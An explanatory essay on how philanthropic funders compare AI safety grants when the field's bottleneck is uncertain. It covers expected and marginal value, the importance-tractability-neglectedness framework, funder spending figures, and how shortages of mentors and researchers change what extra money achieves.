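# How to compare AI safety projects for funding when the bottleneck is uncertain

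## The funding decision and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. AI companies and governments pay for some of this work, but many of the independent research groups, training programmes and policy organisations depend on grants from a small number of philanthropic funders. Each funder has a fixed annual budget and must choose among several quite different kinds of work while unsure what is holding the field back.

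A hypothetical foundation with $10 million could fund research on detecting deception in AI models, double the size of a training programme for new researchers, back a policy group in Washington, start an organisation that audits AI companies, or hire two more people to find and assess grants. The best choice depends on what the field is short of, which the foundation doesn't know. If the field is short of money, the research grants are probably best, because capable researchers are waiting for salaries. If it is short of experienced researchers, the same grants mostly bid up the pay of people who would have done the work anyway, and the training programme looks better.

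### Six terms

A *pathway* is a route by which a funder expects its spending to reduce risk from AI. Training researchers is one pathway, and campaigning for a law that requires safety testing is another.

The *expected value* of a grant is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose the policy grant has a 10 percent chance of securing a law worth 50 units of good, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, the same as a certain gain of 5. A further 5 percent chance of a political backlash that does 40 units of harm would lower the expected value to 3. Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser, lists risk neutrality among its principles in *Grantmaking*. Risk neutrality means treating a long shot and a sure thing as equally good when their expected values are equal.

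*Marginal value* is the good that the next dollar or person does, rather than the average so far. A research group that did excellent work with its first $5 million may have a marginal value close to zero if it can't find anyone else to hire. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a grant round based on this idea. Twelve evaluators gave each application they assessed a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each grant size. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, set similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator, and software used all the curves to calculate recommended amounts.

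Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has historically used a looser version. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, explains that an extra dollar should do about as much good in any of its funds, since otherwise money ought to move to the fund where it would do more. Berger adds that many of the organisation's best grants were far from the margin. Staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less build the organisation themselves, and the decision to fund it was then easy. A funder that only ranks the applications it receives will miss such grants.

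*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another donor would certainly have paid for a training cohort, then paying for it changes nothing about the cohort, however good it is. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives a contrasting example. Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Catherine Brewer, who works on grants at Coefficient, thinks they probably wouldn't have started it if Coefficient had answered more slowly.

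The *funding bar* is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. In its global health work, Coefficient looks for grants that do at least 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It does not apply that number to AI safety, where its bar is a matter of judgement but still limits what it funds. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI grantmaking at Coefficient, was asked in the comments on his *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) why well-regarded groups still had room for millions more. One of his answers was that a group can have useful things to do with more money that don't clear the bar.

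A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so adding more of the other inputs does little. If a laboratory has plenty of computing power but nobody able to supervise new researchers, its bottleneck is supervisors. The bottleneck also changes over time. According to Berger, a lack of talented people and of clarity about what to do limited Coefficient's early AI grants, from 2015 on. By early 2025, its technical team thought the main constraints were money and talent, and no longer a shortage of useful research directions. A year later, Muehlhauser named grantmakers, the people who find and assess projects, as the scarce input. A funder that kept to a single diagnosis from 2015 would have misallocated money for years.

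### Who allocates the money

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and supplied the 2025 figure privately, so 80,000 Hours is not an independent source for it. But the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds what, calculates the same $400 million from the grants that Coefficient lists publicly. Any unlisted grants would add to that total, so the figure is, if anything, too low.

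Coefficient Giving itself reports giving over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria to housing. It reports $157 million for technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. If the $400 million includes that $157 million, more than half of its AI money went to policy, training and other work outside technical research.

The $1 billion for 2026 is a planned figure. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year because some teams would spend time creating organisations that could absorb much more funding in 2027 and 2028. By May, Muehlhauser expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus money from other donors Coefficient advises.

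Longview Philanthropy mostly designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Tallinn. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems.

The OpenAI Foundation, the newcomer, owns a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, none of which the bulletin counts as AI safety. Its grantmaking has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same tax filing, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and had already paid out several hundred million.

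Very little of that billion is for AI safety in the narrow sense. Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* allocated the planned spending to disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* later described more than $130 million of resilience grants in preparation. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models.

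| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $400M | over $1B planned | AI safety grants | 80,000 Hours |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | money it directed; the 2026 figure doubles the growth of the first half-year | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | an estimate for AI resilience, including biosecurity and cybersecurity | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
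| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M planned | the 2025 figure is an estimate | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
| SFF | $34.9M | $20M to $40M | all causes, mostly AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2026 |

Including the smaller funds that the bulletin lists, philanthropic spending comes to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, up from about $9 million in 2017. If the plans hold, Coefficient's share falls from nearly three quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. These sums are rough because some money is counted twice, as when one funder gives to another that regrants it, and some may not be paid out. About $9.7 million of SFF's 2025 total, for example, depends on the recipients raising matching donations. SFF's list also includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project.

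Governments and companies also run grant programmes, on a smaller scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which funds research with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the project's total at more than £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and has received over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists.

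The largest omission from all these totals is AI companies' internal spending on safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates this at about $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies a guess at the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover overheads and computing. The inputs date from around 2023, when Anthropic had 164 employees and perhaps 10 to 40 of them worked on safety. The companies have grown enormously since, so the figure is now useful mainly as an illustration of the method.

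Spending on academic research is no easier to estimate. The same overview puts it anywhere from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related work counts as safety. This uncertainty matters for the foundation with $10 million because its counterfactual impact depends on what others already fund. If three companies have large teams on a problem, the next philanthropic dollar there probably buys less than a funder would estimate from the public totals.

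### Why judgement does so much of the work

A charity that hands out malaria nets can choose at random which villages get them first and then compare deaths. Funders can't run that kind of trial for an AI catastrophe, because it has not happened and there is only one world to observe. If it never happens, no one will know which grants deserve the credit. In its own list of achievements, Coefficient Giving credits its global health grants with saving over 100,000 lives, but describes its AI grants as support for people who went on to do important work.

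The record is also short. Coefficient's first grant to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was $250,000 in 2019, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows. The programme now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure is a decent proxy for what a funder cares about, but MATS admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and people that strong and keen might have entered the field anyway. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would help to separate the programme's effect from the effect of selection, but it would not measure how much risk the extra researchers remove.

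It can also take years of grants to tell from results alone which funders choose well. Funders in this field mostly practice "hits-based giving", in which they expect a few large successes to make up for the rest. If one grant in a hundred is a hit, a funder that makes 200 grants expects two hits, while a funder with twice the hit rate expects four from the same number of grants. The weaker funder will still get four or more by luck about one time in seven. Some grants also do harm. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted advocacy that set off a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

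So funders rely on a mix of personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, according to 80,000 Hours. They use explicit calculation for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress. Longview Philanthropy has its staff ask what would happen without the grant, what its key premises are and why it might fail. It recommends a grant only if at least two staff members find it exceptional. Staff also write down numerical predictions and later compare them with the results. Making predictions is the most valuable of these habits because a funder can score them within a year or two, although the scores measure near-term results and not the effect on risk.

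Careful judges can differ widely, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round shows. Its Freedom panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation, while its Main panel recommended $12,000. The Main panel recommended $1,423,000 for SecureDNA, and the Freedom panel $77,000. The panels' different themes explain some of the disagreement, though SFF notes that evaluators crossed those boundaries a good deal. An allocation rule that funds the grants with the highest marginal value first can also turn a small difference of opinion into a large difference in dollars. Even so, an applicant's grant depended heavily on who read the application.

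### Where the methods came from, and the order of use

The formal tools for comparing projects are older than the field of AI safety. In the 1960s, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford developed decision analysis, a way to choose under uncertainty by combining probabilities with stated values, and to estimate what information is worth before buying it. Health economists later applied the same methods to medicine. They compared treatments by the cost of an additional year of healthy life, and by the 1990s they were calculating whether a further clinical trial was worth running. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, estimated the cost-effectiveness of charities. Its partnership with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, which began applying that style of reasoning to AI safety in 2015. AI safety funders can borrow the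 formulas, but they have less data to put into them than health economists, who usually have trial results.

A funder would start by estimating what the next dollar achieves on each pathway, as if money were the only scarce input. It would then correct those estimates for shortages of people, which requires evidence on who is scarce in late 2026. Training programmes and other field-building need separate treatment because their benefits arrive years later and through other people's work. Projects that are worth much more or much less if another project goes ahead also need separate treatment.

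It makes sense to compare the options in a table only after correcting the numbers, because a table can make uncorrected numbers look more reliable than they are. The funder can then vary its assumptions and see which of them change the ranking. Most won't, but for the few that do, it can calculate what knowing the answer would be worth, compare that with the cost of finding out, and decide whether to spend the next few months on research or send the money now.

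## Estimating what the next dollar achieves

The foundation with $10 million wants to know how much good one more dollar would do on each pathway. We assume for now that money is the only thing in short supply. Even then, nobody can observe the answer, so funders split it into three parts that are easier to guess, usually abbreviated ITN. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do, tractability is how much of the problem extra money would solve, and neglectedness is how little money the problem already gets.

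The method works best on similar problems. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding. If the two diseases respond equally well to research, and deaths are a fair measure of importance, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research does about 12.5 times as much good (100 ÷ 8) as one for cancer research. Both assumptions are open to dispute, but they are explicit.

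### The formula

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version of the framework around 2013, when GiveWell was looking for new causes. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky (2014) used importance, tractability and "crowdedness" but didn't multiply them together. He thought he could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important or an unimportant one, but he wasn't very confident even of that. So he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one of the three criteria and did fairly well on the others.

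The mathematics came from Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents the result as a product of three fractions:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

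The fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", since each appears in one numerator and one denominator, and leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose that solving 1 percent of the problem of deceptive AI models would do 100 units of good, and that 1 percent more money would solve another 0.02 percent of it. If the world spends $50 million a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 2 percent increase, which would solve 0.04 percent of the problem and do 4 units of good.

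Cotton-Barratt arrived at the same three factors by asking what a funder gains by spending a dollar on a research problem of unknown difficulty now instead of in a year. He assumed that the extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where z is the total spent so far. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z. He identifies B with importance, k with tractability and 1/z with neglectedness. He hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors, and he treats the match as some evidence that they are the right ones.

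His example is nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's level. The value of a dollar is then

0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22

Because the formula uses a logarithm, its result is not very sensitive to difficulty. If fusion needs 10,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the return on a dollar only halves, to $11. The result is much more sensitive to whether the problem has a solution at all. With a 1 percent chance of success instead of 50 percent, a dollar spent on fusion returns 43 cents.

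### Why value falls as spending grows

If importance and tractability stay the same as current spending, x, grows, their product is a constant, k, and the marginal value of a dollar is k/x. Adding up the marginal values gives a total benefit of k·ln(x), plus a constant. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* also works through this step. Returns are therefore logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, k × ln 2, or about 0.69k.

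Suppose the field's spending grows as Coefficient's does, from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026. With x in millions,

(k / 1,000) ÷ (k / 400) = 0.4

The last dollar of 2026 does 40 percent as much good as the last dollar of 2025. The additional $600 million averages about 61 percent as much per dollar, because its first dollars do more good than its last. If the funding bar hasn't moved, a type of grant that was worth twice the bar in 2025 would now be 20 percent below it.

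Cotton-Barratt shows that returns are roughly logarithmic whenever the difficulties of a field's problems are spread over several orders of magnitude and harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and does the same amount of good. The result doesn't depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. He simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers working blindly on all of them at once. Raising total effort from 200 to 1,000 units cut the marginal return to about a quarter, whereas exactly logarithmic returns would have cut it to a fifth.

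Some evidence from real fields suggests that every doubling of money buys the same progress. If so, progress should follow a straight line over time when money grows exponentially. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher reported that pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. US drug approvals have also risen roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt grants that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. Applying the curve to AI safety, a much younger field, is an extrapolation.

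### How solid the 40 percent is

How fast marginal value falls depends on the age of the field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If AI safety still behaves like a new field, marginal value is proportional to 1/√x, where x is funding, and an increase from $400 million to $1 billion reduces marginal value to 63 percent of its earlier level.

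The result also depends on what x includes. Coefficient is only one funder. Philanthropic spending from all funders rises from roughly $550 million to $1.8 billion over the same year, which would leave marginal value at 31 percent of its starting level. But research accumulates, so perhaps x should instead be everything spent to date. If the field had spent $1.5 billion by the end of 2025 (an invented figure) and added $1 billion in 2026, marginal value would fall only to 60 percent.

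Fusion is worth having whenever it arrives, but a method for controlling dangerous AI systems has a deadline, because it is worth most if it exists before the systems do. Here x is roughly all the money the field will spend before that deadline. A dollar spent in 2025 counts towards the same total as a dollar spent in 2026, so growth in spending lowers the value of both. A funder that realized in 2025 that the billion was coming should have lowered its estimate of what its own grants that year would achieve.

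These estimates hold k fixed, but k can rise. A new research technique can open up problems that are inexpensive to solve. Each percentage point of progress on safety may also be worth more now if dangerous systems are closer than they were a year ago. A 2.5-fold rise in k would cancel the fall. That is a large rise for one year, but it is conceivable in a field that moves this fast. A funder who expects it should say which of the two changes it is counting on.

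Returns can also increase with spending, at least for a while. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first money into an empty field may go on set-up costs such as offices, hiring and finding out what to do. Returns can also rise when projects make one another more valuable. Feng thinks that many real fields follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, then rapid growth, then a plateau. One of his examples is solar power, which looks crowded, since investment in renewable energy reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng argues that each new installation still helps to build up the grids, storage and supporting industries that make the next one more useful. That may well be true of the industry, but it doesn't follow that a philanthropist's $1 million makes much difference to it.

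AI safety has well over a hundred times as much money as it had in 2017, so set-up costs are a weak reason to expect increasing returns in the field as a whole. They could still matter for a new pathway within it, such as auditing AI companies.

### Where the boundary of the problem goes

ITN estimates go wrong most easily when the "problem" is vague. One common mistake is to credit an approach with the whole problem it addresses. Suppose that research on detecting deception could, with unlimited money, remove at most a fifth of the risk from AI, because the rest comes from people misusing AI systems or from companies ignoring the test results. An estimate that uses the whole risk as the importance is five times too high. The logarithmic curve won't reveal the mistake, because it keeps rising however much money the funder adds.

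Another error comes from a popular rule of thumb that the tractability of most problems falls within a range of about 100 to 1. The rule is based on logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a problem's budget produces the same amount of progress. A problem with a tenth of the normal tractability would then need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, to match the progress that one doubling produces on a normal problem. Such an increase would go most of the way to solving most solvable problems, so few of them can be much less tractable than that. Similar reasoning limits how much more tractable than normal a problem can be.

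Now suppose that detecting deception and auditing AI companies have equal ITN scores, and an advocate of the first wants to win. The advocate redefines it as "making sure that advanced AI goes well for all future generations", which includes questions such as how to share out the resources of other planets. Solving the new problem would be worth 1,000 times as much. Almost nobody spends money on the added questions, so neglectedness hardly changes. Tractability must fall, but by the rule of thumb it falls by at most 100 times. The new score is

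1,000 × 1 × 1/100 = 10 times the old one

and the money still pays the same researchers to do the same work. The mistake is in the 100. The researchers solve the same piece of a problem that is now 1,000 times larger, so tractability has really fallen by 1,000 times and the score should not have moved. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. "Preparing for advanced AI" is a natural name for a field, and it is easy to picture complete success at it without asking which parts anyone knows how to work on.

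80,000 Hours warns of the opposite bias, that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks better than global health as a whole because it is one of the best parts of global health to work on. Both warnings are right, because the narrow problem looks better when someone estimates all three factors honestly, but assuming tractability instead of estimating it makes the broad problem look better.

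A funder can just as easily measure importance broadly and neglectedness narrowly. It might count all the harm from deceptive AI as the importance, but count only the $20 million a year that philanthropists spend on preventing it. If AI companies spend another $200 million on equally useful work, the problem is one-eleventh as neglected as the funder thinks. This could happen in practice, because AI companies' spending on safety is the largest unknown in the field's accounts. To correct the error, the funder can either count all $220 million or keep the $20 million figure and lower its estimate of tractability, since doubling $20 million adds only 9 percent to the total effort. 80,000 Hours usually does the second.

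Comparing only one kind of spending causes a similar problem. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is underfunded by comparing it with climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, five to eight times what they plan to spend on AI safety in 2026. But philanthropy is a tiny part of what the world spends on climate change, as the figure for renewable energy shows. Counting all spending would probably make AI safety look even more neglected.

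80,000 Hours scores problems on an ITN scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100, and it calls three points or less a close call. The tenfold gain from redrawing a boundary equals two points, and the drop to 40 percent from a year of extra spending equals less than one. So when a funder compares AI safety with, say, pandemic prevention, the effect of the new money is smaller than the ordinary noise in an ITN estimate. The drop still matters when the funder decides how much to spend on AI safety this year or next, because importance and tractability are mostly the same in both years and their errors cancel.

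### Whether neglect is a good sign

If all funders in AI safety were competent and had the same values and information, an area's neglectedness would not predict how much good the next dollar does there. Suppose they had $400 million to divide between research (k = 300) and policy (k = 100). They would move money until the marginal values were equal, at $300 million for research and $100 million for policy, and the next dollar would then do the same good in either area. A newcomer who saw that policy got a third as much money, and assumed that the two were equally important and tractable, would wrongly conclude that a dollar for policy did three times as much good.

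The formula still holds, because the newcomer's mistake was to assume that k was equal. But if the other funders know something about a pathway, its low funding is evidence of a low k. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. The foundation therefore needs to find out why a pathway is short of money.

The rest of the world plausibly neglects AI safety for a bad reason, which is that companies and governments give little weight to future generations. A funder who does care about them should therefore expect to find good opportunities that others have left. Neglect within the field is weaker evidence of a good opportunity, because Coefficient, the largest funder, already tries to even out marginal value across its funds. If it gives little to some pathway, its staff may have looked and decided against it, or they may never have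 looked, since Coefficient says it is short of grantmakers. The first explanation would count against funding the pathway and the second would count in favor, and the foundation could probably learn which is true by asking Coefficient.

*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection, that splitting the estimate into three fractions adds nothing. The middle terms cancel, so one could insert anything there, and the formula divides by zero for a problem that nobody works on. One reply in the comments is that the split is useful because people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole, and that the formula is meant for small additions to existing spending. Limiting the formula to small additions avoids the division by zero, except on a pathway that nobody funds yet. But tractability is often no easier to estimate than the whole, and then the split doesn't help.

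The same essay describes problems that yield almost nothing until someone solves them, such as developing a vaccine. Even if half of a safety technique protects nobody, early dollars can do more good than late ones in Cotton-Barratt's model, because nobody knows in advance how much money finishing will take and each dollar buys some chance of success. The expected benefit can therefore follow a smooth curve even when the actual benefit arrives all at once.

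Critics also complain that ITN assumes diminishing returns. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) answers that the formula is just the chain rule from calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. That is correct, but a funder who treats tractability as constant is still assuming diminishing returns. Without that assumption, the funder has to estimate tractability again at each level of spending.

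After a decade of using the three criteria, Coefficient now gives more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to judge even a few years ahead. Multiplying the three factors gives them equal weight, since a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold, but a funder can still trust its estimates of tractability less. If those estimates are mostly noise, the funder should pull them towards the average so that the ranking depends more on importance.

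### Estimating one project directly

A project can be a much better or worse use of money than the problem it addresses would suggest. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* lists a 2016 critique by Michael Dickens about when the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework doesn't apply. The clearest case is choosing between specific projects. Once a funder knows enough about a project to estimate its effects, it doesn't need to assess the problem's importance and neglectedness first.

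Take a $3 million grant to start an organisation that audits AI companies. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a company lets the auditors in, then a 25 percent chance that they find a serious flaw that the company would have missed, then a 50 percent chance that the company fixes it in time, which would do 100 units of good. The expected value is

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units

or about 1.7 units per $1 million. The ITN estimate for research on deception was 4 units per $1 million, so research looks better. But if each of the three probabilities should be half as large, the grant is worth an eighth as much, and a funder who likes the founders could easily be that optimistic. Long chains of guesses are no more reliable here than in ITN.

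80,000 Hours recommends direct estimates when there are data on similar projects and a common measure of success, as there often are in health. It considers them extremely hard for political advocacy and original research, which make up most AI safety work. A funder can partly avoid this difficulty by comparing a project with a familiar one instead of estimating its effect on the risk from AI. The foundation may have no idea how much an auditing group would reduce that risk, but a fair idea of whether three years of the group's work would be worth more than three years of work by a research group it already funds.

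ITN is more useful earlier, when the foundation has no applications to compare and is deciding where to look. *Doing Prioritization Better* argues that people who compare only the projects they can think of will miss whole areas, and that people who compare only problems will overlook practical obstacles, such as a shortage of projects ready to start. It estimates that staff at ten organisations spend 89 percent of their time on such comparisons ranking options within one cause, 9 percent ranking causes and 2 percent ranking projects across causes. The 89 percent figure is probably too high because it includes the equivalent of 32 full-time people at GovAI, a research centre that mainly studies AI policy and risks, but the imbalance would remain without them.

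A funder estimating a project directly also has to consider who would do the work. If the auditing group can't hire experienced auditors, its chance of getting access to an AI company is much lower than 40 percent, even if auditing is very neglected.

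## How a shortage of people changes the value of money

An auditing group needs both money and experienced auditors, and a grant supplies only the money. The grant's value depends on how well the group can use money to make up for the auditors it lacks. The group could buy better software or hire and train beginners, but it might find that nothing replaces an experienced auditor.

### Research made from two inputs

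Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. The output here is useful safety work. One input, P, is the number of people with some scarce skill. The other, M, is everything else that money buys, such as computing, offices and junior staff.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the pay of skilled people rises by 10 percent relative to the price of other inputs. With an elasticity of 0.5, an organisation that wants the same output as cheaply as possible will raise its ratio of other inputs to skilled people by about 5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it will raise the ratio by about 20 percent, and with an elasticity of zero, it can't change the ratio.

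If the elasticity is the same at every ratio, the production function is

Y = (a·M^r + (1 − a)·P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight on money, between 0 and 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this formula for research at AI companies. At σ = 1 the exponent r is zero and the formula breaks down, but close to that point it approaches M^a × P^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. As σ approaches zero, only the scarcer input matters. A second bus is useless without a second driver.

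Let M and P both equal 1 today, give them equal weights, and double the money while the number of people stays the same. At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and output becomes

1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5/1) = 1.33

| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the money | Output with 10 times the money | Value of the next dollar after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | same as today |
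| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 32% of today's |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 3% of today's |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | nothing |

The elasticity of substitution between money and people greatly affects how much output grows when funding rises tenfold, but it has little effect when funding doubles, unless the elasticity is close to zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never reach twice today's level without more people, however much funding grows. After a tenfold rise in funding, one more skilled person adds 3.3 times as much output as before.

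With no change in the number of people, the planned 3.3-fold rise in philanthropic spending from 2025 to 2026 would multiply research effort by 2.1 if money were a perfect substitute for people, but by only 1.5 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The true increase should be larger because the number of people is also growing. With logarithmic returns, the benefit grows more slowly than the effort. Doubling the money at an elasticity of 0.5 raises effort by a third, which adds k × ln 1.33, or 0.29k, to the benefit, whereas doubling the effort itself would add 0.69k.

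### What the elasticity might be

There seems to be no estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in AI safety, so a funder has to use one from elsewhere. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary equipment and workers in the United States.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the ratio of computing to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means computing replaces researchers easily. But experiments need more computing as the leading models grow, so they also made an estimate based on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. This lowered the elasticity to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically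 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs staff and experiments in fixed proportions.

The same 27 data points support nearly opposite conclusions. They are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A funder shouldn't put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI did none of the research work before 2025. Money can now buy AI agents that do part of a junior researcher's job, so it is probably a better substitute for juniors than it was in their data. I am much less confident that the same is true for mentors.

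The elasticity can also differ between one programme and the whole field. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) mentions Houthakker's 1955 result that many producers that each use inputs in fixed proportions can together behave like a single Cobb-Douglas producer. If some programmes need a mentor for every two fellows and others need one for every ten, extra money can go to the latter, but a funder supporting only one programme doesn't have that option.

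*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents an early model that divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and lets users choose the elasticity of substitution between them. Cook and Corlouer thought the field had more research than influence, relative to the importance of each, so if the two were very poor substitutes, the best plan was to spend quickly to gain influence. The model can also make research more expensive as the field grows, for the case where progress depends on problems that only a few people can solve. But it counts skilled researchers and technical knowledge as a single stock, so it can't show a shortage of mentors separately.

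### Twenty mentors

Suppose a training programme has 20 mentors, whose employers already pay them, and each can supervise four fellows. A fellow costs $100,000. The number of places is the smaller of

money ÷ $100,000 and 4 × mentors

The first $8 million fills 80 places. If the foundation gives its whole $10 million, the last $2 million adds nothing unless it pays for more mentors.

What should the foundation be willing to pay for one? The shadow price of an input is how much the best achievable result improves with one more unit of it. Say the foundation thinks that a fellowship does as much good as $150,000 spent at its funding bar. One more mentor makes room for four more fellows, each worth $50,000 more than they cost, so the shadow price is

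4 × ($150,000 − $100,000) = $200,000

If it can hire new mentors for $120,000 each, it should. The remaining $2 million would pay for four more mentors and 15 more fellows, with $20,000 left over.

With a budget of $6 million, the same programme would need only 15 of its mentors, and the shadow price of another mentor would be zero. The mentors are the same at both budgets, so a shortage of people can appear just because a funder has become richer.

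In practice, the number of fellows per mentor is seldom completely fixed. If research managers took over enough supervision for each mentor to handle five fellows, there would be room for 20 more fellows, as many as five extra mentors would add. If supervising four beginners stops a good researcher from doing research, the foundation should also add the value of that research to the $120,000.

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) measured something close to a shadow price. It used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administrative work. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Together, these medians imply that an hour free of administration is worth about $680 of research funding.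 The medians may belong to different people, the choices were hypothetical, and some professors would not spend the freed hour on research. Still, the result suggests that many professors are shorter of time than of money.

### Why the next researcher costs more than the average one

The programme's first 80 fellows cost $100,000 each. The 81st needs a new mentor and costs $220,000. The average over all 81 is only about $101,500, so a funder that looks at cost per fellow in the annual report would hardly notice that the cost of adding a fellow had more than doubled.

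The next fellow may also be weaker than the average one. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) found that when Denmark added PhD places from 2002 on, the average IQ of those who enrolled fell. IQ is a crude measure of research ability, but any programme that picks the best applicants first has to accept weaker ones when it grows. If the next four fellows are each worth $110,000 instead of $150,000, the shadow price of a mentor falls from $200,000 to $40,000, and hiring one for $120,000 is a mistake.

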